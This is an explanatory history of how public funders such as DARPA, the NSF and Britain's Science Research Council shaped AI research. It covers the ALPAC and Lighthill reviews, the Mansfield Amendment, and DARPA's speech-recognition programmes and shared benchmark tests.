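# How public research funders have steered which AI capabilities got built

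## Who the public funders are and how they can direct research

Public research funders are government bodies that pay others, mostly in universities and companies, to do research. Since the 1950s they have paid for a large share of the work behind artificial intelligence (AI), including programs that translate, transcribe speech or drive cars. People who study AI policy call these abilities capabilities. Funders have also stopped paying, sometimes abruptly, and AI researchers have argued ever since about how much the cuts harmed their work.

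AI research began with private money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American computing from the advisory arm of the US science academies, AI grew out of work at Bell Laboratories and IBM and a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, to which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. Governments then funded most of the field's growth, and in the United States most of that money came from the Defense Department. It is less clear whether officials chose the direction of the research or paid for what researchers already wanted to do.

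### The funders

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, is the funder that comes up most often. The Eisenhower administration set it up as ARPA in 1958, months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Van Atta (2008) writes that its job was to keep a lead in military technology and "prevent technological surprise". DARPA leaves most choices to programme managers, officials who each design a research programme, choose the teams and can end their contracts.

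At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), researchers mostly propose their own ideas and other scientists judge them. Congress created the NSF in 1950, though the National Research Council does not count it as a significant force in computing until later in that decade. Britain's research councils also rely on panels of researchers, but set aside some money for themes the councils choose. The European Commission publishes calls for proposals within multi-year research programmes. Groups of universities and companies from different countries bid, and outside experts score the bids. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, the industry ministry of the postwar decades, tended to choose a national project in consultation with the big electronics companies and then divide the work among them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the newest of these funders,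 follows DARPA in hiring programme directors for a few years and letting them decide what to fund.

A panel of established researchers will rarely vote to abandon the work their peers are doing, but a single programme manager with a budget can quickly redirect a field, for better or worse. The Good Science Project, which studies how governments fund research, names the freedom of programme managers as one of the two biggest differences between DARPA and funders like the NSF. The other is that DARPA has a customer, the armed services, which may or may not want the result.

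### Five instruments

Public funders direct research most loosely when they give open-ended grants to laboratories they trust. Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that ARPA funded in the 1960s, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council. With such a grant, the funder steers research almost entirely by choosing the laboratory.

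A programme with numerical targets sets the goal but leaves the method open. In 1971 ARPA asked speech researchers to build, within five years, a system that could handle a 1,000-word vocabulary and get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time (Alspector and Dietterich, *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, 2020). A shared test also standardises measurement by giving all teams the same data and task and having a neutral body score the results with one agreed measure. The US National Bureau of Standards did this scoring for DARPA's later speech programmes.

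Prize contests pay for winning, so they can attract people who would never have applied for a government contract. DARPA's races for driverless vehicles are the best-known example. Finally, a funder can ask an outside expert or committee to judge a field, which mostly leads to cuts. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Together with a similar American review, it led DARPA to move money out of robotics.

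### ARPA's first AI money

In June 1961 the Defense Department told ARPA to work on command and control, meaning the systems through which commanders follow events and direct their forces. This led ARPA to create a computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider became its first director in October 1962.

Licklider described the job much later to the historians Aspray and Norberg in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988). He remembered a budget of about $14 million, at least half of it already promised to a single software contractor, the System Development Corporation. He hoped to support about ten laboratories with the rest. He thought a laboratory needed at least $300,000 to do anything useful, and he wanted at least one to get well over a million. He chose laboratories by their people and reputation, and he liked places where several groups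 worked near each other, because nobody knew whether to believe a result from a group working alone.

Licklider himself received very few reports. Other military research offices turned his orders into contracts and chased the progress reports. His director, Jack Ruina, had much bigger programmes to oversee and only wanted to hear occasionally whether things were on track. Licklider called this "benign neglect".

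ARPA funded AI research on a much larger scale than researchers were used to. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had started the AI project at MIT in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. ARPA was now supporting whole laboratories at MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and would soon support one at Stanford, where McCarthy moved in 1963. Allen Newell, who led the work at Carnegie, wrote that nothing like it had been "in our wildest imaginings".

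The AI pioneers remembered these years as free of pressure for immediate applications, and they seem to be right about that. But Licklider took an active role as a funder. He told Aspray and Norberg that MIT could choose its own projects as long as they included AI and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. When a good researcher refused to put milestones into a proposal, Licklider practically wrote the proposal himself.

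*J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) shows that Licklider pushed time-sharing. Of the first nine organisations that his office funded in 1963, eight had projects related to time-sharing, including all four that received money for AI. Douglas Engelbart, a researcher in California, wanted to build an interactive workstation around a local computer, but his grant required him to connect to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica instead. Engelbart recalled the first year as very unproductive.

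Early ARPA money strongly steered computing towards machines that people could work with directly, and AI benefited as a related field. Licklider did not expect much from AI soon. In 1958 he had told the US Air Force that machines would need another 10 to 20 years before they could do much military thinking alone. Kita suggests that Licklider funded AI anyway partly because he admired Minsky, McCarthy and other young researchers around them, and had been looking for ways to fund them. Licklider also argued that AI researchers were working on problems that happened to be basic to command and control, but he carefully avoided promising an early application.

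### The Mansfield Amendment

By the end of the 1960s, during the Vietnam War, many Americans objected to the military's hold on university science. In *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the U.S. Congress barred the Defense Department from spending that year's funds on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause, section 203, became known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. The American Institute of Physics reported that some campus researchers dreaded having to defend "relevant" work to militant students, while many others were glad to see the military's influence shrink.

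The National Research Council treats the amendment as the most important of the outside pressures that turned ARPA's AI funding towards applications. The numbers from the time are less dramatic. Mansfield asked Congress's auditors to check what had happened, and they reported in June 1970, in GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. The Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 basic research projects out of about 6,600. Only 220 of those involved money from the 1970 budget, $8.8 million in all, or roughly 2 per cent of that year's research funds. (The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors do not stay in the service long enough.)

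ARPA reviewed its 403 projects and disqualified none. The auditors thought it had interpreted the law generously. The projects they questioned included one to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, at a planned cost of $9.6 million. The Defense Department's leadership had not defined the law's phrase "direct and apparent". The Navy's sorting scheme had a category for projects that could comply if their title or statement of objectives were rewritten.

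The strict wording did not last long either. In October 1970 the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which required only that a project have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, "a potential relationship to a military ...". The law also called for the NSF to provide a larger share of government support for basic science.

ARPA's director testified to Congress that he and his deputy had already gone through every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and pushed the work towards defence. In his view, section 203 repeated criteria he was already using. The amendment added a written record of each project's military relevance.

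Paperwork can change research, though. From January 1970, every request for a new or extended ARPA project had to include a section on its relevance to a specific military function. Around the same time, Lawrence Roberts, who became head of the computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which made it easier for outsiders to question. The National Research Council found that funding for MIT, Carnegie and Stanford hardly fell, but demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. Officials who must write down a military use for each project will probably come to favour projects whose military use is easy to describe.

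How far research drifts from military needs depends on who is in charge. The Good Science Project describes the computing office of the 1960s as interpreting "useful to the military" to mean roughly whatever was good for the country. Under George Heilmeier, who ran the whole agency in the 1970s, the interpretation was much narrower.

### Steering, acceleration and neglect

Whether the Mansfield Amendment redirected AI research depends on what ARPA would have funded without it. Every claim about a funder's influence needs a similar comparison. A funder steers research if it changes what researchers work on, or how fast a capability arrives, compared with what would have happened without the funder. That alternative is called the counterfactual. Acceleration is steering that makes a capability arrive sooner than it would have in the counterfactual.

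Suppose that in year 0 a government starts funding a machine that reads handwritten addresses, and the machine works in year 10. The programme's effect depends on what would have happened without it. If a company working on the same problem with its own money would have succeeded in year 12, the programme brought the machine forward by two years. If the company would have finished in year 10 anyway, the programme did not speed it up. And if the programme hired its engineers away from another project, which then finished late, that delay should be counted against the programme too.

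Historians can't observe what would have happened without a funder, so they have to infer it from who else had money and what they intended to do with it. The evidence for early AI is mixed. An internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, and Licklider recalled that most other military research offices were afraid to fund it, with the Office of Naval Research as an exception. That suggests ARPA's money mattered a great deal. But Licklider also admitted that his budget gave people a reason to refuse the Office of Naval Research more money for computing, so some of what ARPA paid for might have found a sponsor without it. He also described his role in time-sharing as speeding up existing work. He expected to stay only a year, so he bought into projects that others had started and helped to finish them. Without ARPA's money, AI would probably have been a smaller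 field that moved more slowly, but this is a guess.

Neglect means that a line of research gets little or no money. Deliberate neglect results from a decision not to fund, as when Licklider turned down a proposal on the mathematics of digital systems. He was fairly sure it was excellent, but he did not understand the subject well enough to judge it, so he sent the man to people who had money for mathematics. Neglect by default happens without anyone deciding. Licklider hoped to create a new research centre in Texas or the Midwest, but he "never did really get around to that".

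Deliberate and default neglect leave very different evidence. A decision not to fund something has a date and usually a document, so the field can be compared before and after it, while default neglect leaves almost nothing to find. Judging the effect of a deliberate cut also requires a counterfactual, since the cut matters only if no other funder replaces the money. GAO noted that the NSF's budget request for 1971 rose after the Mansfield Amendment, partly so that the NSF could pick up good projects that the Defense Department and other agencies had dropped.

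Differential technology development is the policy of delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. A public funder that adopted this policy would use its money to influence which kind arrives first.

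## The reports that cut funding for American machine translation and British AI

Two expert reviews, one in the United States in 1966 and one in Britain in 1973, are the best-known cases of public funders turning against a kind of AI research. AI researchers have blamed both for long funding shortages. But the funders ordered each review because they already had doubts, so it isn't obvious how much either review affected funding.

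### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954 in New York, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the New York Times and other major newspapers put the story on their front pages the next day.

The system had a vocabulary of only 250 Russian words and six rules of grammar, and the team gave it about sixty sentences to translate. Hutchins (1994) lists their subjects, which ranged from mathematics and metallurgy to politics and military affairs. Each word had codes for the rules that applied to it, such as swapping two words when English and Russian order them differently. This was an early rule-based system, a program whose knowledge people write by hand as rules.

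The team had built the program for a small, fixed set of sentences, so its success showed very little about ordinary text. Expectations rose anyway, and Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported an estimate by Léon Dostert of Georgetown that translating scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

The NSF gave MIT $18,700 for translation research that October, and by 1962 a single NSF grant to MIT was worth $225,000. Prószéky notes in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* that American officials wanted machine translation mainly because of the Cold War, and Russian into English came first.

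The best count of spending on American machine translation is in *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, the government-funded committee that evaluated the field. The committee counted $19.8 million up to 1965. The Air Force paid $9.6 million, the NSF $6.6 million, the Army and the CIA about $1.3 million each, and the Navy nearly $1 million. All of the CIA's direct grants went to Georgetown.

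The committee's total is probably too high. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that the United States spent nearer $12-13 million on machine translation research, because the committee had included its own costs, some British work, and $1.4 million for a linguistics project at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. Much of the Air Force's money probably went into computer equipment.

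### How ALPAC reached its verdict

In October 1963 the director of the NSF, on behalf of his own agency, the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who published a similar attack on speech recognition in 1969. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, according to Hutchins.

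The committee accepted two reasons for a government agency to fund this kind of research. The work could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it could promise early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee concluded that agencies had funded machine translation mostly for practical reasons, so it studied translation as a whole and asked whether machines would improve it.

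The committee found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. No intelligence organisation that the committee encountered was demanding more money for human translation. The country spent roughly $22 million a year on translation, and the committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to spend large sums on mechanising such a small trade. It also suggested that heavy users of Soviet papers learn Russian, since several studies indicated that a scientist could learn to read papers in his own field in 200 hours or less.

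Machine translation didn't save much money either. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division had a working system, but human editors had to correct its output, which brought the cost to about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. The division's own translators cost $40, outside contractors $33 and the Joint Publications Research Service about $22. The machine system took 109 days on average to deliver a document, mostly because of editing, production and queues, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

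Uncorrected machine output cost only about $8 per 1,000 words, but people took longer to read it. ALPAC worked out the saving per 1,000 words like this:

saving = cost of human translation − cost of machine translation − (reader's hourly cost × number of readers × extra reading hours)

Human translation cost $21.60 per 1,000 words and machine translation $7.63, a saving of $13.97. But each reader needed an extra 0.08 hours, or about five minutes, to get through 1,000 words of raw machine output. At $10 an hour, that extra time cost 80 cents per reader, so eighteen readers were enough to cancel the saving. One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90 per cent of its translations.

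The result depends heavily on reading time. The committee assumed, from its own experiment, that raw output took twice as long to read. It also quoted a test by the American Institutes for Research in which readers were only 21 per cent slower. With that figure, the saving would disappear at 65 to 85 readers. That is still well short of 175, though not everyone who gets a copy will read it. The readers in that test also understood 25 to 29 per cent less of the raw output, which the formula leaves out.

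John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, tested the quality of six English translations of passages from a Russian book about machines and thought, three made by people and three by computers. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen people who could read scientific Russian each rated 144 sentences on a nine-point scale, without knowing which came from a machine. The students gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that readers could get the general idea, but only after considerable study. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones.

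The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". But it still wanted agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without requiring any foreseeable benefit to translation. It also wanted practical work on translation, such as better ways to measure quality and computer aids for human translators. It liked a system at a German military translation agency, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. Translators without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average.

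Some people at the academy feared that funders would read the report as a reason to cut computational linguistics too. Pierce therefore added an estimate that the subject needed $2.5 to $3 million a year from the NSF, spread over four or five centres. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation and related work, which was about $2 million a year.

### What happened to the money

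Hutchins (2010), in *Machine Translation*, writes that the ALPAC report effectively ended most research funding for the next decade. In his 1996 article, he wrote that substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years. His evidence is mainly a list of projects and their end dates, and several ended too early for the report to be the cause. The universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962 and Harvard in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, received no funding after 1963. Confidence in machine translation had also been falling for years. Hirst, in *Computational Linguistics*, describes a harsh 1960 survey by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the field's first full-time researcher. Bar-Hillel argued that a computer could never translate well without human help, because resolving ambiguities often takes general knowledge of the world.

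The committee's own figures show that funding was more uneven. The Air Force spent $1.5 million in 1959, $561,000 in 1962, just over $2 million in 1964 and $680,000 in 1965. The NSF's new grants more than doubled between 1961 and 1964. Machine translation was therefore in trouble before 1966, but one of its two biggest funders was still increasing its support. The report probably stopped some research that would otherwise have continued.

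Afterwards the field shrank to very little. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, counted only a few American institutions with projects, including the University of Texas, the CIA and Georgetown, despite its loss of funding, and wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". Wayne State University continued its work until 1972 and Texas until 1975. In 1968 the researchers' professional association dropped "Machine Translation" from its name.

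Hirst reports that the cuts spread to Europe and the Soviet Union, where many projects also closed. But Hutchins argues that Europe and Japan kept making progress while American research turned inwards. The German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978, and by the 1980s large companies and the European Communities were running translation systems.

### What ALPAC's critics said

Hutchins agrees with the committee that the translations were poor and that the results did not seem to justify the money. His main complaint is that the committee considered only the need of American officials and scientists for Russian documents in English. It ignored demand from exporters and demand for every other language pair, which its count of idle translators in Washington could not have revealed.

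He also thinks the committee chose its evidence unfairly. It printed samples from four systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were more readable. But the 1954 program only had to handle sentences that its builders had picked, and two of the four newer systems were experimental prototypes, which the committee did not mention. When it asked translators to correct machine output, eight found this harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. In the main text, the committee quoted at length one translator who hated the task.

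Other critics were angrier. One accused the committee of a "hostile and vindictive attitude" and of concealing data. Winfred Lehmann, who led the Texas project and had given evidence, wrote decades later that he still remembered "the sneer on Pierce's face". Friedrich Krollmann, who had worked on the German glossary system that the committee admired, made a more useful objection, arguing that the committee had badly underestimated the value of low-quality translation.

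### Lighthill's review of British AI

Britain's review began partly with requests from the two main AI groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, for money to buy expensive American computers. A large grant from the Science Research Council had helped to set up Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, which Donald Michie ran. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes quarrels there over administrative work and access to computers. The psychologist Richard Gregory left for Bristol in 1970 with money from another funder, the Medical Research Council.

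The council's head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and claimed £491.40 in expenses for 39 days' work. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer, so the review was less independent than it looked. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

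Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The survey divides AI into three categories, A, B and C. A stands for advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or assembling products. C stands for computer-based research on the central nervous system, which uses programs to test theories in psychology and neurobiology. B stands both for building robots and for the bridge this work was supposed to provide between A and C. Lighthill used "robot" loosely, so B also included programs that played chess or held a conversation about toy blocks.

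He thought A and C had clear aims and respectable, if disappointing, results, and that B had neither. Without B, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field. Engineers could judge the automation work and biologists could judge the brain research.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If a program has ten choices at every step, there are a million routes through six steps and a trillion through twelve, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. He concluded that general methods would keep failing outside toy problems, and that programs worked well only when people had put a lot of detailed knowledge into them. His example of success was a program that used extensive expert knowledge to work out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.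 Chess programs also relied on human judgement about what makes a position good, and they still played only as well as an English county club player. On machine translation, he cited the American review of 1966 and said that nothing since had given reason to doubt its conclusion.

The strongest evidence against Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd, a student at MIT, which could discuss a simulated table of blocks in ordinary English. Lighthill praised it warmly. But it needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a very small world, and he expected attempts to extend it to fail because of the combinatorial explosion.

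### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied to Lighthill that area B should stand for basic research. It sought the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and he credited it with almost all the new ideas used in the other two areas. He said AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had responded with heuristics, rules of thumb for where a program should look first. "One simply cannot know at this stage", he said, whether heuristics would be enough for large problems. This was the right reply, because Lighthill had good evidence that existing programs failed on bigger problems but much weaker evidence that later ones would too.

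But Sutherland was not much help to British AI. He wrote that Britain had little first-class basic work in the field and that much of its research was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against immediately spending a large sum such as £1 million, preferring to send young researchers to America, buy a compatible computer and support a few good people generously for five to seven years.

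Michie rejected Sutherland's gloomy view of British research. He complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot work. Robots, he argued, were test equipment for theories of intelligence, as wind tunnels are for aerodynamics. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy also objected to Lighthill's three categories, writing that if readers took them seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". He noted too that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Yet Michie had once drawn a map of the field very similar to Lighthill's. Agar found that Michie's earlier report for the council showed the field as a dumbbell with a question mark on the bar.

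British scientists were divided over Lighthill's criticisms. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him, but warned that it would be "disastrous" to conclude that nobody should support AI. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, also mostly sided with Lighthill. He valued AI for what it could show about the human mind, and coined the term "cognitive science" for that work. Eleven American researchers, including Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute, wrote to Flowers in May 1973. The next month Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy on BBC television.

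### Which laboratories lost money

According to Bushell, funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. He gives no figures, and there is better evidence about what happened to people than to grants. Michie's department suffered most. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974, and Michie was sidelined at Edinburgh, where AI research continued under new arrangements. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had "greatly helped" it to flourish, but he had an obvious interest in thinking so. That same year, Needham and another reviewer recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which casts doubt on his claim.

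Research that fitted Lighthill's preferred categories, such as work on vision and psychology, was easier to defend. Gregory's laboratory in Bristol had its own funder and did not depend on the council's view of AI. Britain did not try to expand AI research on a large scale again until after a review meeting in September 1982, which led to the AI part of the government's Alvey programme.

### Comparing the two reviews

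ALPAC was right about the quality of the machine translation of its day, and its cost comparison mostly holds even under an assumption about reading speed more favorable to machine translation. But it wrongly treated demand for translation as fixed. People who would never pay a human translator may still want a rough translation if it costs almost nothing. The committee could not have known how cheap computing would become, though Victor Yngve of MIT, one of its witnesses, told it that rapid advances in computers would probably make machine translation economical if it proved possible.

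Lighthill correctly saw that the AI programs of his time needed a lot of human knowledge about each problem. He also reported a widespread view that nobody would build highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and this proved right. He was too pessimistic about specific abilities such as handwriting recognition, which he called "completely out of reach". Like the American committee, he judged goals largely by the methods people were using to pursue them. Programs that learn from large collections of examples later overcame many of the failures he described.

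The American cut was partly a deliberate decision not to pursue a capability. Agencies had funded work on a machine that would translate Russian science into readable English, and their advisers told them that such a machine was neither close nor necessary. Nobody on the committee recommended cutting the study of language by computer, so any harm to that research went beyond the committee's advice. More money for the methods of the 1960s would probably not have produced good translation much sooner. Prószéky writes that rule-based systems did not improve significantly even after researchers added grammar and meaning, and the large collections of digital text that statistical methods need became available only around the early 1990s. But the cuts may well have delayed more modest tools for translators and companies.

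The motives in Britain were more mixed. Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the council had several reasons to hesitate, including the price of American computers and the feuds at Edinburgh. But his doubts about general-purpose robots and programs gave the council a scientific reason not to fund them, and that part of the cut was deliberate. The cut probably did little to delay AI worldwide, because the American effort was, by Michie's estimate, at least twenty times larger. Britain mainly lost experienced researchers and the chance to train new ones. Sutherland had warned that such losses would hold back the practical work Lighthill wanted to keep.

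## Speech recognition and DARPA's shared tests

In 1971, DARPA began a five-year programme to make computers understand speech. It ended the programme even though the researchers met their targets. When the agency returned to speech in the mid-1980s, it instead managed the work through regular tests, which later spread to most of AI.

### A thousand words in five years

The programme, Speech Understanding Research, took its targets from a study group under Allen Newell. They included a 1,000-word vocabulary and a limit of 10 per cent errors in meaning. The system also had to accept connected speech, in which people don't pause between words, from many speakers. To keep the problem manageable, the group let researchers pick a narrow subject and restrict the grammar. The system could use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech, which would take about three seconds on the computer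 the group had in mind, one that carried out 100 million instructions a second.

DARPA paid five main contractors to build systems and four other organisations for specialist work, according to Breaux, Curran and Huff (1977), in *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*, the proceedings of a government conference. The sums were fairly large for the time. Bolt Beranek and Newman, one of the five, gave the value of its two-year contract as $1,041,261 in its progress report *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976).

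Carnegie Mellon University, formerly the Carnegie Institute of Technology, got the best results. Its speech group built several systems that it expected to throw away. Reddy, the group's leader, explained why in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a paper he gave at the same conference. A speech system involves 10 to 15 major design choices with three to ten options each, which makes somewhere between a million and a hundred million possible designs. The choices also affect one another, so nobody can test them one at a time.

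Hearsay-I, which the group demonstrated in June 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. Each module could guess at part of the sentence or check the others' guesses, and they communicated through a shared data store called a blackboard. In chess, the meaning module used the position on the board to rule out moves that made no sense. Hearsay-I got 7 per cent of words wrong on chess, for which its builders had trained it carefully, but 45 per cent over a wider range of tasks.

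James Baker's Dragon system, from April 1974, used one large network in which each path was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Dragon followed all the paths at once and chose the one that best matched the recording. It got 51 per cent of sentences wrong, against 69 per cent for Hearsay-I, but was five to ten times slower.

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Reddy demonstrated in September 1976, combined the two. It kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one step to the next. At each step it kept only the best path so far and those that scored almost as well. This method, now called beam search, prevents the explosion of possibilities that Lighthill thought would defeat AI programs outside toy worlds. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and handled requests to find documents. It misunderstood 5 per cent of requests and used roughly a tenth of the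 computing that the targets allowed.

Harpy beat Hearsay-II, a more ambitious design on which the group had spent most of its effort. Hearsay-II's cooperating modules could in principle handle sentences that did not fit a fixed grammar. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, presented it as a general framework for solving problems with independent processes, and other AI groups tried the same approach on images. Reddy described its accuracy as similar to Harpy's, but his own figures don't support this. Hearsay-II got the meaning wrong 16 per cent of the time with Harpy's simple grammar and 26 per cent with a richer one. It was also 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy. The targets measured accuracy on a narrow task, so they favoured Harpy, which took more advantage of the task's limits.

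Harpy was still far from a general speech recogniser. Alspector and Dietterich point out that its training and test recordings came from the same five speakers and that it accepted only a narrow set of sentences. On strings of digits, Harpy got 2 per cent of words wrong when it used sound patterns stored for each speaker. With one set of patterns for everyone, the error rate rose to 7 per cent, and over the telephone to as much as 11 per cent.

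DARPA did not fund a second programme. Reddy described the first as one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget, but he did not discuss why DARPA stopped there. Harpy was too limited for the armed services to use in the field, which probably counted against funding another programme. George Heilmeier, who was running DARPA by then, wanted work with clear military uses. The programme's numerical target also gave it an obvious end point, and once the researchers had reached it, they needed a new argument for more money.

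### Pierce's letter and the funding gap

John Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* called "Whither Speech Recognition?". He argued that a machine could not type out general speech unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He compared the people trying to build such a machine to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In his account, the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it. He wrote that the subject appealed to funders much as "schemes for turning water into gasoline" might.

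By the mid-1990s, programs could transcribe dictated newspaper articles without anything like a native speaker's intelligence, which weakened Pierce's first argument. His complaint about method was much stronger, because researchers who chose their own tasks, recordings and measures of success could always report progress that nobody else could check.

Mark Liberman, a University of Pennsylvania linguist who formerly headed linguistics research at Bell Laboratories, has said that there was no American research money for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986. He blames Pierce's two publications. The letter is a doubtful cause, though, because DARPA began its big speech programme two years after Pierce wrote it.

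The gap was also less complete than Liberman's dates suggest. When the conference met in December 1977, more than a dozen government agencies were supporting work on voice technology. Breaux's co-chairman, Commander Mike Curran of the Navy, said that total spending by government and industry was rising despite the end of DARPA's programme, but that money was moving from basic research to engineering. Agencies were paying for products such as voice data entry for air traffic controllers, which needed only a small vocabulary. DARPA had stopped funding long-term work on large vocabularies and connected speech, and none of these agencies had obviously taken its place.

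### How the shared test worked

In the mid-1980s DARPA was spending heavily on AI through its Strategic Computing programme, but its officials still saw speech recognition as a risky investment. Liberman credits the restart in 1986 to the programme manager Charles Wayne. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of how AI researchers measure progress, credits the original idea for the tests to another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, who had only a small budget in 1985. In this account, Wayne, who had just transferred from the National Security Agency, saw the idea's potential and organised the first contest in 1987. The paper draws on interviews with DARPA and standards officials who had introduced the tests, so it may well be right about Sears, and both accounts agree that Wayne made the idea work.

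Wayne needed a programme that a sceptic like Pierce could not dismiss as salesmanship. It ran like this:

1. DARPA chose a narrow task and defined it exactly, such as transcribing spoken questions to a naval database.
2. It supplied recordings of many people doing the task, with correct transcripts. Every team used the same recordings to build its system.
3. The organisers held back some of the recordings. On the test date, the teams ran their systems on these without seeing the transcripts.
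4. The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, scored everyone's results in the same way.
5. The teams had to explain their methods to each other. Then they prepared for the next round, typically about six months later.

Step 3 is the most important because a program can do well on recordings it has already met by storing the answers. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) set out when a test score is a fair estimate of how a program will do on new material of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the program, randomly sampled from that material, and large enough. They also note that Bill Highleyman had outlined much of the scheme in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and had sent his data to other researchers. Highleyman was a student and could not make a whole field adopt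 his idea, but DARPA had the money to do so.

The standard score was the word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's transcript with the correct one and counts the words that are wrong (substitutions), missing (deletions) or added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words actually spoken

Suppose a caller says "show me all the flights from Boston to Denver today", which is ten words, and the system writes "show me all flights from Austin to Denver to day". The system has dropped "the" (one deletion), replaced "Boston" with "Austin" and "today" with "day" (two substitutions), and added an extra "to" (one insertion). That is four errors in ten words, or a word error rate of 40 per cent.

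Only one of those errors would annoy the caller. The measure gives a wrong city the same weight as a missing "the", which makes it cruder than the measure of meaning DARPA had used in the 1970s. It can also exceed 100 per cent if a system adds enough words. But two people who score the same transcript by the same rules will get the same number, so the result is very hard to dispute.

### Statistics against rules

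According to Koch and Peterson, the 1987 contest had two entrants. Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based system, and Bolt Beranek and Newman entered a statistical one that used a hidden Markov model. The statistical system won narrowly, which surprised everyone. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical system won clearly.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a chain of steps. The speaker chooses words, each word becomes a series of basic sounds, and each basic sound produces a stretch of the recording. The model has a probability for moving from each step to the next and a probability for each kind of noise that a step can produce. Programmers estimate all these numbers from transcribed recordings. The steps are hidden because the program only has the recording, so it has to work backwards to the words. It looks for the words W that make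 this product as large as possible:

P(recording | W) × P(W)

The first factor is how likely the recording would be if someone had said W. The second is how likely people are to say W at all. In the airline example, suppose the recording fits "Austin" slightly better than "Boston", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If 3 per cent of callers ask for Boston and only 1 per cent for Austin, the products are 0.012 for Boston and 0.005 for Austin, and the program correctly writes "Boston". A statistical system gets such preferences from the data, whereas a rule-based system needs a person to think of them and write them down.

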